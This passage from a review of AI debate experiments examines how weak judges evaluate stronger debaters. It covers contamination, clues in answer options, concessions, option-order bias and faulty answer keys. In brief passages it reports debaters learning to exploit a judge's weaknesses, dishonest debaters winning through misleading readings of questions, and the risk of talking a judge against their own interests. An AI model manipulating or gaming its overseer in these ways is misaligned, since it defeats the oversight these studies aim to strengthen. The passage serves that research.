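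Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also used debate to train models on maths under a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, while the judge became easier to mislead. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset, a collection of competition problems called MATH, and their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of it. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In both studies, trained debaters could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues controlled this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

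Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and selecting the best. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates. The researchers then calculated how often the solution that scored best was correct. This costs about $500 per question, which explains the small sample.

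Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a critic generally improved it, but selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. Replies from the proposer helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer helped more than debate did.

Arcadia's results suggest that the critic may not need training. Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view after preliminary runs in which debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a fixed critic could be good enough when the generator is choosing among ten or twenty solutions, but over a long training run the generator has time to learn what that critic overlooks. Arcadia's researchers suggest that training the critic might matter only once the generator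 has begun to exploit an untrained one.

### Would the gains carry over to open-ended work?

Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate for tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. They warn that when a question has no agreed answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could point out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

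Short, checkable answers mainly reduce the work left for the judge after the critic has spoken. Suppose a critic says that a program returns 7 for an empty list when the problem asks for 0. The judge can check this by tracing a few lines of code, without trusting anyone. But suppose the critic says that a drug trial is misleading because the treated patients were younger. The judge has to decide whether age matters for this disease, whether the researchers adjusted for it, and how much the objection should count against an otherwise good study. The proposer may have a reasonable answer to each point, so replies that added nothing on code could be essential here, or they could confuse the judge.

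Arcadia's argument for starting with checkable problems is reasonable but has an exception. Debate can fail to help on a maths problem because the judge could already evaluate the solution, as happened when Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge. Such a failure is weak evidence about tasks the judge can't evaluate alone. Failure is more informative on problems where the judge does badly and the critic does well.

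Grading only the final answer also makes these experiments unlike most real work, where the reasoning matters too. Elasky and colleagues initially left maths out of their study for this reason. In one of their trial debates, the proposer reached the right number after assuming, without proof, which sequence of values was the best one. The critic accepted the assumption, and the solution counted as correct because its answer matched the key. A judge who rejected it for the missing proof would have been marked wrong.

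Kenton and colleagues describe how grading by final answer makes the judge's job harder. Even if the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, the final answer may still be right, and the judge has to work it out independently to be sure. Much of debate's appeal was that a judge could rule on one disputed step instead of solving the whole problem, and this kind of grading removes some of that benefit.

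Elasky and colleagues propose grading whole solutions against a rubric instead. This would reward a critic for finding a bad step even when the final number is right. But someone has to write the rubric and decide whether each step meets it, and people can disagree about both, which maths questions were meant to avoid. Formal proofs of the kind Arcadia used avoid this problem because a computer can check every step, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be written as formal proofs.

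## How much can the judge answer before the debate starts?

A judge who already knows the answer to a question can reach the right verdict however badly the debate goes. The judge may know it from general education, as when a chemist judges a question about acids. A model may also have seen the question or its source text in training, which is called contamination. Or a judge may have heard an earlier debate about the same text. In the captain's trial, someone who had already judged why she turned back could easily say whether the distress call was genuine.

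BoolQ is one of the tasks on which Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge, but general knowledge can make up for the missing text. For example, most judges don't need an article to answer whether the Danube flows through Vienna (an invented question). Kenton and colleagues think that models probably know much more about BoolQ's questions than about QuALITY's. They still recommend trying new protocols on BoolQ first, because the articles are short and the results mostly followed the same patterns. Their main results average BoolQ with the two other hidden-text tasks, which probably makes debate's average gain smaller than it would be without BoolQ.

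### The arithmetic of prior knowledge

Suppose a judge knows a share *k* of the answers on a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest. The no-help baseline is then

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2.

Suppose a debate settles half of the questions the judge doesn't know, and the judge still guesses on the other half. Accuracy then rises by (1 − *k*) ÷ 4. The table shows this gain for three values of *k*, along with its standard error with 128 questions in each condition.

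| Share the judge knows (*k*) | No-help baseline | With debate | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 5.1 points |
| 0.8 | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 3.3 points |

Debate is equally useful in every row because it always settles half of what the judge doesn't know. But on the most familiar dataset, the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the researchers would probably report that debate had no significant effect. Asking the same 128 questions in both conditions and comparing the answers one by one would lower the standard error to about 2.8 points, which is still too large for the gain to be significant.

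Reporting the share of the gap recovered corrects for part of this problem. If the full-text ceiling is 100%, that share is 50% in all three rows. However, its standard error grows from about 9 percentage points when *k* is 0 to about 23 when *k* is 0.8, because the gap has shrunk to ten points.

If a judge is also confidently wrong about a share *w* of the questions, the baseline becomes *k* + (1 − *k* − *w*) ÷ 2. A judge who knows 20% of the answers and is wrong about another 20% scores 50%, the same as one who guesses every time, so a baseline near 50% doesn't prove that the judge knows none of the answers.

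### What did judges know about the QuALITY stories?

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without help, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even on 400 questions, the largest set they used, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

The model may still have remembered some of the stories. The questions had fooled hurried readers and came with a tempting wrong answer, so a model that chose whichever answer seemed more plausible might score below 50%, and remembering a few plots could bring its score back up. If it remembered 10% of the answers, it would need to get only 42% of the others right to reach 48%.

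The human judges probably didn't know a fifth of the answers, even though their 60% would imply that in the simple model above. They are unlikely to have read the stories, and no judge saw two questions about the same story, so an earlier debate can't explain the ten points above chance either.

The judges may have known how adventure stories usually go, or picked up clues from the wording of the options. Radhakrishnan's model judge, which had trained on other QuALITY questions, reached about 67% without seeing any arguments, so the questions and options probably did contain clues. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had also spent two months reading debates about similar stories. They got no feedback on their verdicts after initial training, but they could still have noticed what the more convincing answers had in common.

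The 60% could also be due to luck. It comes from 480 judgements on only 24 questions, about 20 per question. If all 480 were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the result would clearly be better than chance. But people often share a hunch about which answer sounds right. If everyone always agreed, there would be only 24 independent results and the standard error would be 10 points. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Khan and colleagues also found that the order of the two options affected people more when they had no transcript, as we would expect if many of them were guessing.

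The uncertainty about this baseline has little effect on the main result. If the true baseline were 50%, debate would have closed 76% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, instead of 70%.

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues seem to have known even less. Their opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in all but 3%. This can be consistent with the 60%, because the two studies measured different things. A judge who slightly prefers one answer might write down 52% but would have to choose that answer if forced to pick, and such slight preferences could be right 60% of the time. The judges also had little reason to think hard about their opening probability, because their score depended only on the final one.

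Some judges were misled by their intuitions even though opening probabilities were near even. Michael and colleagues report that the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition in 29% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, which is only about seven debates. Khan and colleagues, who used a slightly different definition, attributed 5% of the wrong verdicts in their debates to intuition or prior beliefs.

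Like Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues let a person judge only one question about each story. The rule is sensible because people may remember a story from an earlier debate, but it limits how many questions each person can judge. This helps to explain why Khan and colleagues' figure for people judging without help is based on just 24 questions. Model judges don't remember earlier debates unless researchers put those debates in the prompt or the training data, so they could answer the same 400 questions in every experiment.

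### Test questions in the training data

Using fiction makes general knowledge less useful but doesn't prevent contamination. GPT-4 had probably seen the QuALITY stories in training, and a model judge could also have seen the questions. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from QuALITY's training set and 41% from its development set, both of which include answers. They then released their debates for others to train models on. A newer model may therefore have seen the story, the question, the answer and a debate between two people about it.

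Test questions can get into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copies of the benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, collections of examples for training assistants, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but paraphrases often remain.

The best recent evidence on the exams comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four public base models, meaning models not yet trained further to be assistants. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all the options or context, and the right answer, none of which had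 been in its input.

| Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (main set) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |

A judge that had memorised 34.6% of GPQA and guessed the rest would score 67% on two-option questions without knowing any science. If debate then settled half of the questions it had not memorised, its accuracy would rise by 16 points, compared with 25 points for a judge that had memorised none.

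These percentages are probably underestimates, since a model may recognise the right answer to a question that it can't recite. The researchers recalculated each model's scores after marking all the leaked questions wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. QuALITY and BoolQ were not among the 20 tests, so the results don't show how much current models remember of either.

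Contamination goes back to at least 2023. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found over 16% of MMLU was significantly contaminated for Llama 2, a model from that year. Even a little training on benchmark questions can raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It scored an average of 10.8 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of GPQA's hardest questions, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

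### Exams that the best models have nearly mastered

A judge no longer needs leaked questions to do well on these exams. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Experts with PhDs score 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on MMLU-Pro in September 2026 with 92.4%, according to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro*.

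Firms that test models have begun to drop GPQA Diamond. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, so it has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September and doubled the weight of private test data to 40%. Harder exams may not stay useful for long either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year.

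Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of this progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.9% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, although the base model of the same name did not recite any GPQA question in full. Being able to solve a problem probably makes a judge better at following an argument about it, which memorising the answer may not do.

When the debaters score 96%, they make only about seven mistakes on 198 questions, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. Experiments that use the models' real mistakes as wrong answers, like those of Elasky and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues, would have almost no wrong answers to use. Open consultancy would also be nearly impossible to beat. Researchers can still assign a debater the wrong answer, but the debater would usually have chosen the right one itself and may concede.

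The judge has to be much weaker than the debaters to need their help. The next table uses scores from Vals AI's GPQA Diamond page, where each question has four options. A judge that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4. Solving for *k* lets us roughly estimate what the judge would score without a debate if each question had two options, and how much it would gain from a debate that settles half of the questions it would otherwise guess.

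| Judge | Score with four options | Estimated baseline with two options | Estimated gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 54% | 23 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.2% | 63% | 19 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 65.2% | 77% | 12 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 84.3% | 90% | 5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 97% | 2 points |

The estimates ignore partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one option. They also assume that every judge can use a debate equally well, which is surely false. By these estimates GPT-3.5 has the most to gain, but it would probably struggle to follow an argument about quantum mechanics between two current models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could follow the argument but has almost no room to improve. As models improve, it gets harder to find a judge that needs help with these exams and can use that help.

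### Can researchers keep the judge from knowing the answer?

Newly written questions are the most direct remedy for contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new problems from existing source material. The paper also reports a check for memorised questions, in which models had to fill in a hidden part of each multiple-choice question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on the new problems than on three existing tests, including the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro. They still succeeded sometimes on the new problems, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

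A judge may still be able to answer new questions about familiar facts from general knowledge, so a new story would be better for a hidden-text debate. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* points out that published benchmarks soon get copied to websites and into other datasets, so the story would need to stay private. But debate researchers usually want to publish transcripts so that others can see why a judge went wrong, and a transcript contains the question, both answers and the most important passages. They could publish the transcripts for one batch of stories and keep the other stories private for later experiments.

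Using a deliberately weak judge avoids the need for new questions. An old or small model is an easy choice, but it may read too poorly for the experiment to show whether debate works. Turning off a stronger model's reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues did in one of their 2026 experiments, may preserve more of its ability to understand the debaters. How much this weakens the judge varies between models. In Vals AI's tests, turning off reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score on GPQA Diamond by 19 points but Claude Opus 4.1's by only six. Reasoning must also be off both with and without a debate. If the judge reasoned only when it read a debate, it might do better because of the reasoning, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to debate.

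Whichever judge they choose, researchers should measure its no-help baseline on the same questions and with the same options as in the debates. This takes little work, but it can miss some contamination. A model might not recall any particular story from the question about the captain, but might recall the whole plot from a quote that names her ship. The judge would then score 50% without help and still use its memory during the debate. Researchers could check for this by showing the judge a few neutral passages that contain the same names but no arguments, and seeing whether its accuracy rises.

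Researchers who keep only the questions that the judge gets wrong have to measure the baseline again afterwards. If the judge guesses between two answers every time, about half of its answers are wrong, and its measured baseline on those questions is 0%. If the researchers asked it the same questions again, it would get about half of them right by luck. Even a debate in a language the judge can't read would therefore seem to raise its accuracy from 0% to about 50%.

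Asking each judge for an opening probability gives more detail than an average baseline. Michael and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate how much judges learned, with the formula

log₂(final probability of the right answer ÷ opening probability of the right answer).

A judge whose confidence in the right answer rises from 50% to 90% gains 0.85 bits, while one who starts at 80% and ends at 90% gains only 0.17. A judge whose confidence falls from 50% to 10% loses 2.32 bits. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round in human debates, compared with 0.01 or less in human consultancy and in both debate and consultancy with GPT-4. The averages are low partly because confident mistakes lose so many bits.

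Opening probabilities are harder to interpret when the judge is a model. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident after reading transcripts, and was sometimes more than 98% sure of a choice that it reversed when they swapped the two answers. Averaging over both orders would remove some of this error. With human judges, researchers can also use opening beliefs to assign judges to questions, as Carro and colleagues did so that about half of their judges would start out mistaken.

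## What do the answer options give away?

A judge who knows nothing about a subject may still pick the right option because it looks different from the wrong one. Suppose the options in the captain's trial are "She was running out of fuel" and "She had discovered, by comparing two signatures, that the distress call was forged". Many people would correctly guess the second without reading any of the debate, because a question writer seems unlikely to invent that much detail for a wrong answer.

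Real exams contain similar clues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from MMLU-Pro. One question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six components, and each of the nine wrong options lists three. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. The nine wrong options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the right one is "0" with no unit.

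Sometimes an option stands out only in comparison with the others. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen.

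### Answering without the question

That was an example of a choices-only test, in which a model has to pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave this test to four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2). They used answer options from MMLU, ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage). The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions.

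In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than a baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 got the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 percentage points above that baseline. Scores on ARC and MMLU were lower. HellaSwag is the only one of the three datasets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style probably helped the models there.

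To measure how much a model could learn from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question, then tested it on options from questions not used in training. The last column of the table roughly estimates what the model would score if each question had only two options, assuming that it recognises the right answer to some questions and guesses the rest.

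| Test | Number of options | Score from guessing | Score from options alone | Estimate for two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 67% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 63% |
| TruthfulQA (version 2) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 83% (measured) |

MMLU-Pro probably has more clues than MMLU because GPT-4-Turbo wrote its additional wrong options. Chandak and colleagues also note that GPQA's creators took explicit measures against such clues, whereas SuperGPQA's creators used models to help expand GPQA. This is a reason to trust debate results on GPQA somewhat more than those on SuperGPQA, which Jiang and colleagues also used.

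In Khan and colleagues' early trials, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which Kenton and colleagues also used. In an earlier version of TruthfulQA with four options, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. The creators responded by reducing the wrong options to one, but a trained model could still recognise 83% of the answers.

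Most judges in debate experiments have not trained on the options, so these scores from trained models overstate how much such judges would gain from clues. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without training, and 41% after training. A model that can find the answer from the options alone may also not use those clues when it sees the question. The trained scores are more relevant to judges that learn from correct answers, such as the one in Radhakrishnan's experiment.

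### Is it cheating?

A model may get a high choices-only score for reasons other than superficial clues. In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tested three other explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the test. To check this, the researchers replaced all four options with copies of the right answer, or left them blank, and asked for the correct letter. A model could know the letter only by remembering the original question and its answer letter. Scores were almost never above the baseline, so exact memorisation was probably not the main cause.

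The researchers next asked whether the models were judging each option by itself. A model might have learned, for example, that options containing the word "not" tend to be wrong. When shown the options one at a time and asked whether each was true, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four together, so they seem to have compared the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options, which would fit a difference in style between human and machine writing.

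The third possibility was that the models inferred the question from the options. To test this, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as picking an option directly. In one case, the original question was what happens to a wooden log when it burns, and Llama 2 guessed that it was about the energy stored in the wood. They also looked at 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. Its question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of these cases. The researchers conclude that this ability is impressive but can't explain all of the models' success.

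Newer models are better at picking the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models this way on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and longer reasoning helped only slightly.

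The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Sometimes the models relied on superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Superficial clues were more common in explanations for wrong answers. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. These explanations passed three standard checks, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence.

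The difference between a clue and a good inference is important when testing a model's knowledge. It matters less in a debate experiment, because in both cases the judge can answer without the debaters, but it still affects how far a result would generalise. A supervisor who knows that spiders don't eat grass could use that fact in real oversight. They couldn't count on the right answer being longer, since two answers written by the same system might not differ in style.

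### QuALITY without the story

Pang and colleagues checked QuALITY for clues in two ways. The first was the word-overlap test mentioned earlier, which scored 26.6%. That result is reassuring for a reading test but has little bearing on a debate judge, who can't compare the options with the story.

In another check, closer to a judge's position, they trained models to answer from the question and options without the story. The best of these, DeBERTaV3-large, which had also trained on a larger set of school reading tests, scored 43.3% on the whole test set and 38.2% on the hard half, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model that read extracts from the stories was only 12.1 percentage points more accurate on the whole set. Pang and colleagues suggest that the models may have made poor use of the text, but the options clearly helped too. The models without the story also saw the question,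 so some of their success may have come from common sense about how people behave in stories.

By the same estimate as in the table, 38.2% with four options would be about 59% with two. This is close to the 60% that Khan and colleagues' human judges scored without help. However, their GPT-4-Turbo judge scored only 48%, so an untrained model seems to have found few useful clues in the questions Khan and colleagues selected. One likely reason is that the same person wrote all four options for each question, so a difference in authorship can't give away the right answer.

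Their debaters won more easily with the right answer than with the wrong one. The 48% suggests that this wasn't just because right answers sounded better. If they had, GPT-4-Turbo should have picked them more than half the time without a debate.

### From four options to two

Cutting a question from four options to two raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%, which leaves 50 percentage points for improvement above chance instead of 75. It also removes some clues. If the only options are a car engine and a refrigerator, neither is the odd one out. The two options can still differ noticeably in length or tone, as the TruthfulQA result suggests.

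The difficulty of the new question depends on which distractor remains. Suppose a judge can rule out two of the three wrong options by common sense but can't choose between the third and the right answer. With all four options, this judge scores 50%. If researchers keep the tempting distractor, the judge still scores 50%. If they keep a random one, the tempting distractor remains only a third of the time, and the judge scores

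⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 100% ≈ 83%.

The same judge could therefore score 50% without help in one experiment and 83% in another, even if both used the same questions. This could partly explain why Kenton and colleagues, who used random distractors, found smaller gains than Khan and colleagues, who kept the best distractor.

The distractor that annotators chose as best is not always the one that most tempts a judge. The annotators had read the whole story, and they often disagreed. An option may have tempted them because it mentioned something from another scene, which would mean nothing to a judge who hasn't read the story. A judge may also find an option plausible that a reader would immediately reject. Researchers could find the most tempting distractor for a judge by having people or models choose among all four options without seeing the story, then keeping the most common wrong answer. They should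 use different people or models from the ones who will judge the debates. Otherwise they would be selecting questions for the judge's own mistakes, including unlucky guesses.

### When a debater gives up

A weak distractor also makes the debate easier. One wrong option in the question about bacteria is "Cell wall, ribosomes, plasma membrane". A debater assigned this answer would have to argue that bacteria lack ribosomes, which any biology textbook contradicts. Developers train models to be honest, so the debater may concede. Khan and colleagues found that this was a bigger problem on exams such as MMLU than on QuALITY, where a debater can usually quote something in support of the wrong answer.

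Concessions raise the judge's accuracy without testing whether the judge can weigh arguments. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in 30% of debates, the judge always gets those right, and the judge is right in 60% of the others. Measured accuracy is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%.

If better prompts reduced concessions to 10%, accuracy would fall to 64%, even though the judge would be just as good at deciding contested debates. A researcher choosing prompts by judge accuracy would therefore keep those that made debaters concede. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing prompts by how often the debater wins across both sides, since a debater that concedes loses.

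Concessions can also make debate look better than consultancy. Every debate includes someone defending the wrong answer, but only half of consultancies do. If the adviser also concedes 30% of the time when assigned the wrong answer, concessions occur in 15% of consultancies. With a judge who is right in 60% of the remaining cases, accuracy in consultancy is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 66%.

Debate then leads by six points even though the judge does equally well in both protocols when nobody concedes. In practice, the rates may differ. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy was particularly sensitive to wording, and that minor changes to a prompt sometimes produced concessions on another 2–3% of all questions.

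Concessions were more of a problem when a second model criticised each argument and the debater revised it. A critic could ask for evidence that didn't exist, and the debater with the wrong answer would concede. It helped to repeat the assigned answer, tell the debater not to concede, and let it ignore criticism that would weaken its case. The paper advises against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because this makes concessions more likely. It would also be impossible in real use, where nobody knows which side is wrong.

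A debater can reveal that it is defending the wrong answer without openly conceding. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They therefore followed only 13% of its bad advice, compared with 40% of the bad advice from human advisers. GPT-4 may have argued weakly or chosen unconvincing quotes. The judges may also have been suspicious of any lone adviser, which would have led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because they followed good advice far more often than bad.

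Researchers could report how many debates ended in a concession and give the judge's accuracy on the rest. The questions in the remaining debates would probably be harder than average, because debaters concede most readily when the wrong answer is obviously wrong. Researchers should therefore use the same questions to measure the baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without help. This correction would not remove debates with half-hearted arguments, which are harder to count than open concessions.

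### The order of the options

Of the judges Khan and colleagues compared, GPT-3.5-Turbo most strongly favored answers in a particular position. They also tried using the base version of GPT-4 to get better-calibrated confidence scores, but it always chose answer A.

Suppose a judge can identify the right answer in 60% of debates and picks answer A in the rest. If the right answer is A in 70% of debates, the judge scores 88%. If researchers run every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time, the judge scores 80%. Swapping removes the eight points the judge gained because A was more often right, but it doesn't help the judge decide the other 40% of debates.

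In Khan and colleagues' format, swapping the answers also changes which debater's argument comes first in each round. Comparing results from the two orders therefore can't separate a preference for answer A from a preference for the first speaker, but averaging them balances both.

### Testing for clues and removing them

A high no-help baseline could come from knowledge, clues in the options, or both, because the judge sees the question as well as the options. A choices-only test would help separate them if it used the same judge and the same two options as the debates. Suppose a judge scores 65% from the options alone, 67% with the question, and 80% after a debate. The options would then explain most of the judge's no-help accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, and choosing a more obscure subject would probably do little to reduce it.

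A score near 50% on this test doesn't guarantee that the options contain no clues. GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag on which models did worse when prompted with only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. So if a judge will be trained on right answers, the choices-only test should use a model trained the same way.

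Some clues are easy to remove once someone notices them. In the question about exothermic reactions, Balepur and colleagues replaced the right answer, a car engine, with a gas stove, so that it also belonged in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrongly chose the glass bottle. This is only one example, but the change follows a standard rule for writing exams, that all the options should be similar in content.

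Another solution is to take both answers from the same source. Kenton and colleagues did this with GSM8K by having one model write both the right and wrong programs. Their negated proofs on PrOntoQA show that a shared source isn't enough, because the wrong proof contradicted the facts in the problem. Elasky and colleagues avoided the comparison by asking the judge whether a single proposed solution was correct.

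Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options from ordinary tests. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the answer in the key. In GPQA Diamond, only 126 of the 198 questions were specific enough to answer without the options and had a single right answer. On those questions, the accuracy of models available in 2025 was more than 20 percentage points lower than with multiple choice, and the best model scored about 60%. Debate researchers could use the same method to collect wrong answers that models give on their own, which should be easier for them to defend than assigned ones.

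## What happens when the answer key is wrong or arguable?

Researchers score a judge against an answer key, and some keys are wrong. Suppose the captain admits at the end of the story that she would have flown on despite the forged call if she had had the fuel. The question's writer overlooked this line, so the key gives the forgery as her reason for not flying on. The debater arguing for fuel quotes the admission and convinces the judge, and the researchers count a sound verdict as a mistake. Faulty keys also limit how accurate a judge can appear, because even one who weighed every argument perfectly would be marked wrong on those questions.

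Suppose the key names the wrong option for a share *e* of two-option questions, and the judge picks the truly right option with probability *a* on every question. Measured accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

If the answer key is wrong at random on 5% of questions, a judge who is actually right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 68%. Random errors therefore shrink the measured difference between two protocols but don't reverse it. They also don't change the fraction of the gap recovered, as long as the researchers measure the ceiling with the same key, because the errors shrink every accuracy's distance from 50% by the same proportion.

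Faulty keys do more harm in experiments that use a model's own mistakes as the wrong answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the model answers 95% of the questions correctly. It makes about 49 real mistakes on the 970 questions with correct keys. On the other 30, it gives the true answer 28 or 29 times, and the researchers count these as mistakes too. So more than a third of its supposed mistakes are correct answers, and a judge who accepts them seems to have missed an error. This share grows as models improve, because real mistakes become rarer while the bad keys remain.

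### How good is QuALITY's key?

After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters to rate the answer marked as right in the key, from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters gave a 3, meaning totally ambiguous or arguable, in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1%, and a 1 in 2%. That leaves 87% with a 4 or 5. If a perfect judge matches the key on all of those, on half of the ambiguous questions and on none of the rest, the ceiling is

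87 + 10 ÷ 2 = 92%.

The paper gives 92.5%, perhaps because of rounding or because each 2 also counted as half right. Human debate reached 84%, about eight points below the estimated maximum.

The ratings are only a rough guide. Some debaters had just spent several rounds looking for evidence for the wrong answer, which may have made it seem more defensible. The ceiling could also be higher because people can sometimes guess which answer the question's writer intended, even when they think it is wrong. The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If the ceiling were 92%, two judges chosen in advance would do this at most about 5% of the time, though such a streak is less surprising for the best two of a larger group.

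If the ceiling for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study is also 92.5%, debate recovered 86% of the gap there (28 ÷ 32.5), between the earlier estimates of 70% and 97%.

Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates and 4% of those in human consultancies to questions that assumed something false or had a plainly wrong answer in the key. Each condition had about 25 wrong verdicts, so these figures represent roughly three debates and one consultancy, which is too few to show that such questions affect debate more than consultancy.

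Michael and colleagues had told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. When a question was flawed, the debate was therefore about what the writer had probably meant and what mistakes the writer might have made. Skill at this raises accuracy in the experiment but would be little use elsewhere. When someone asks an AI system an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on that person's situation and reasons for asking, so debaters might have to question the judge about these before committing to an answer. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could abuse this step by talking the judge into a reading that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

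### When the question is ambiguous

Ambiguity was a bigger problem on TruthfulQA. Kenton and colleagues read 12 TruthfulQA debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to support its assigned answer. In two others, the honest debater argued badly, and in two, the judge attended to only part of the question. In one, the judge's logic was faulty, and in the last, the question was impossible to settle without outside information.

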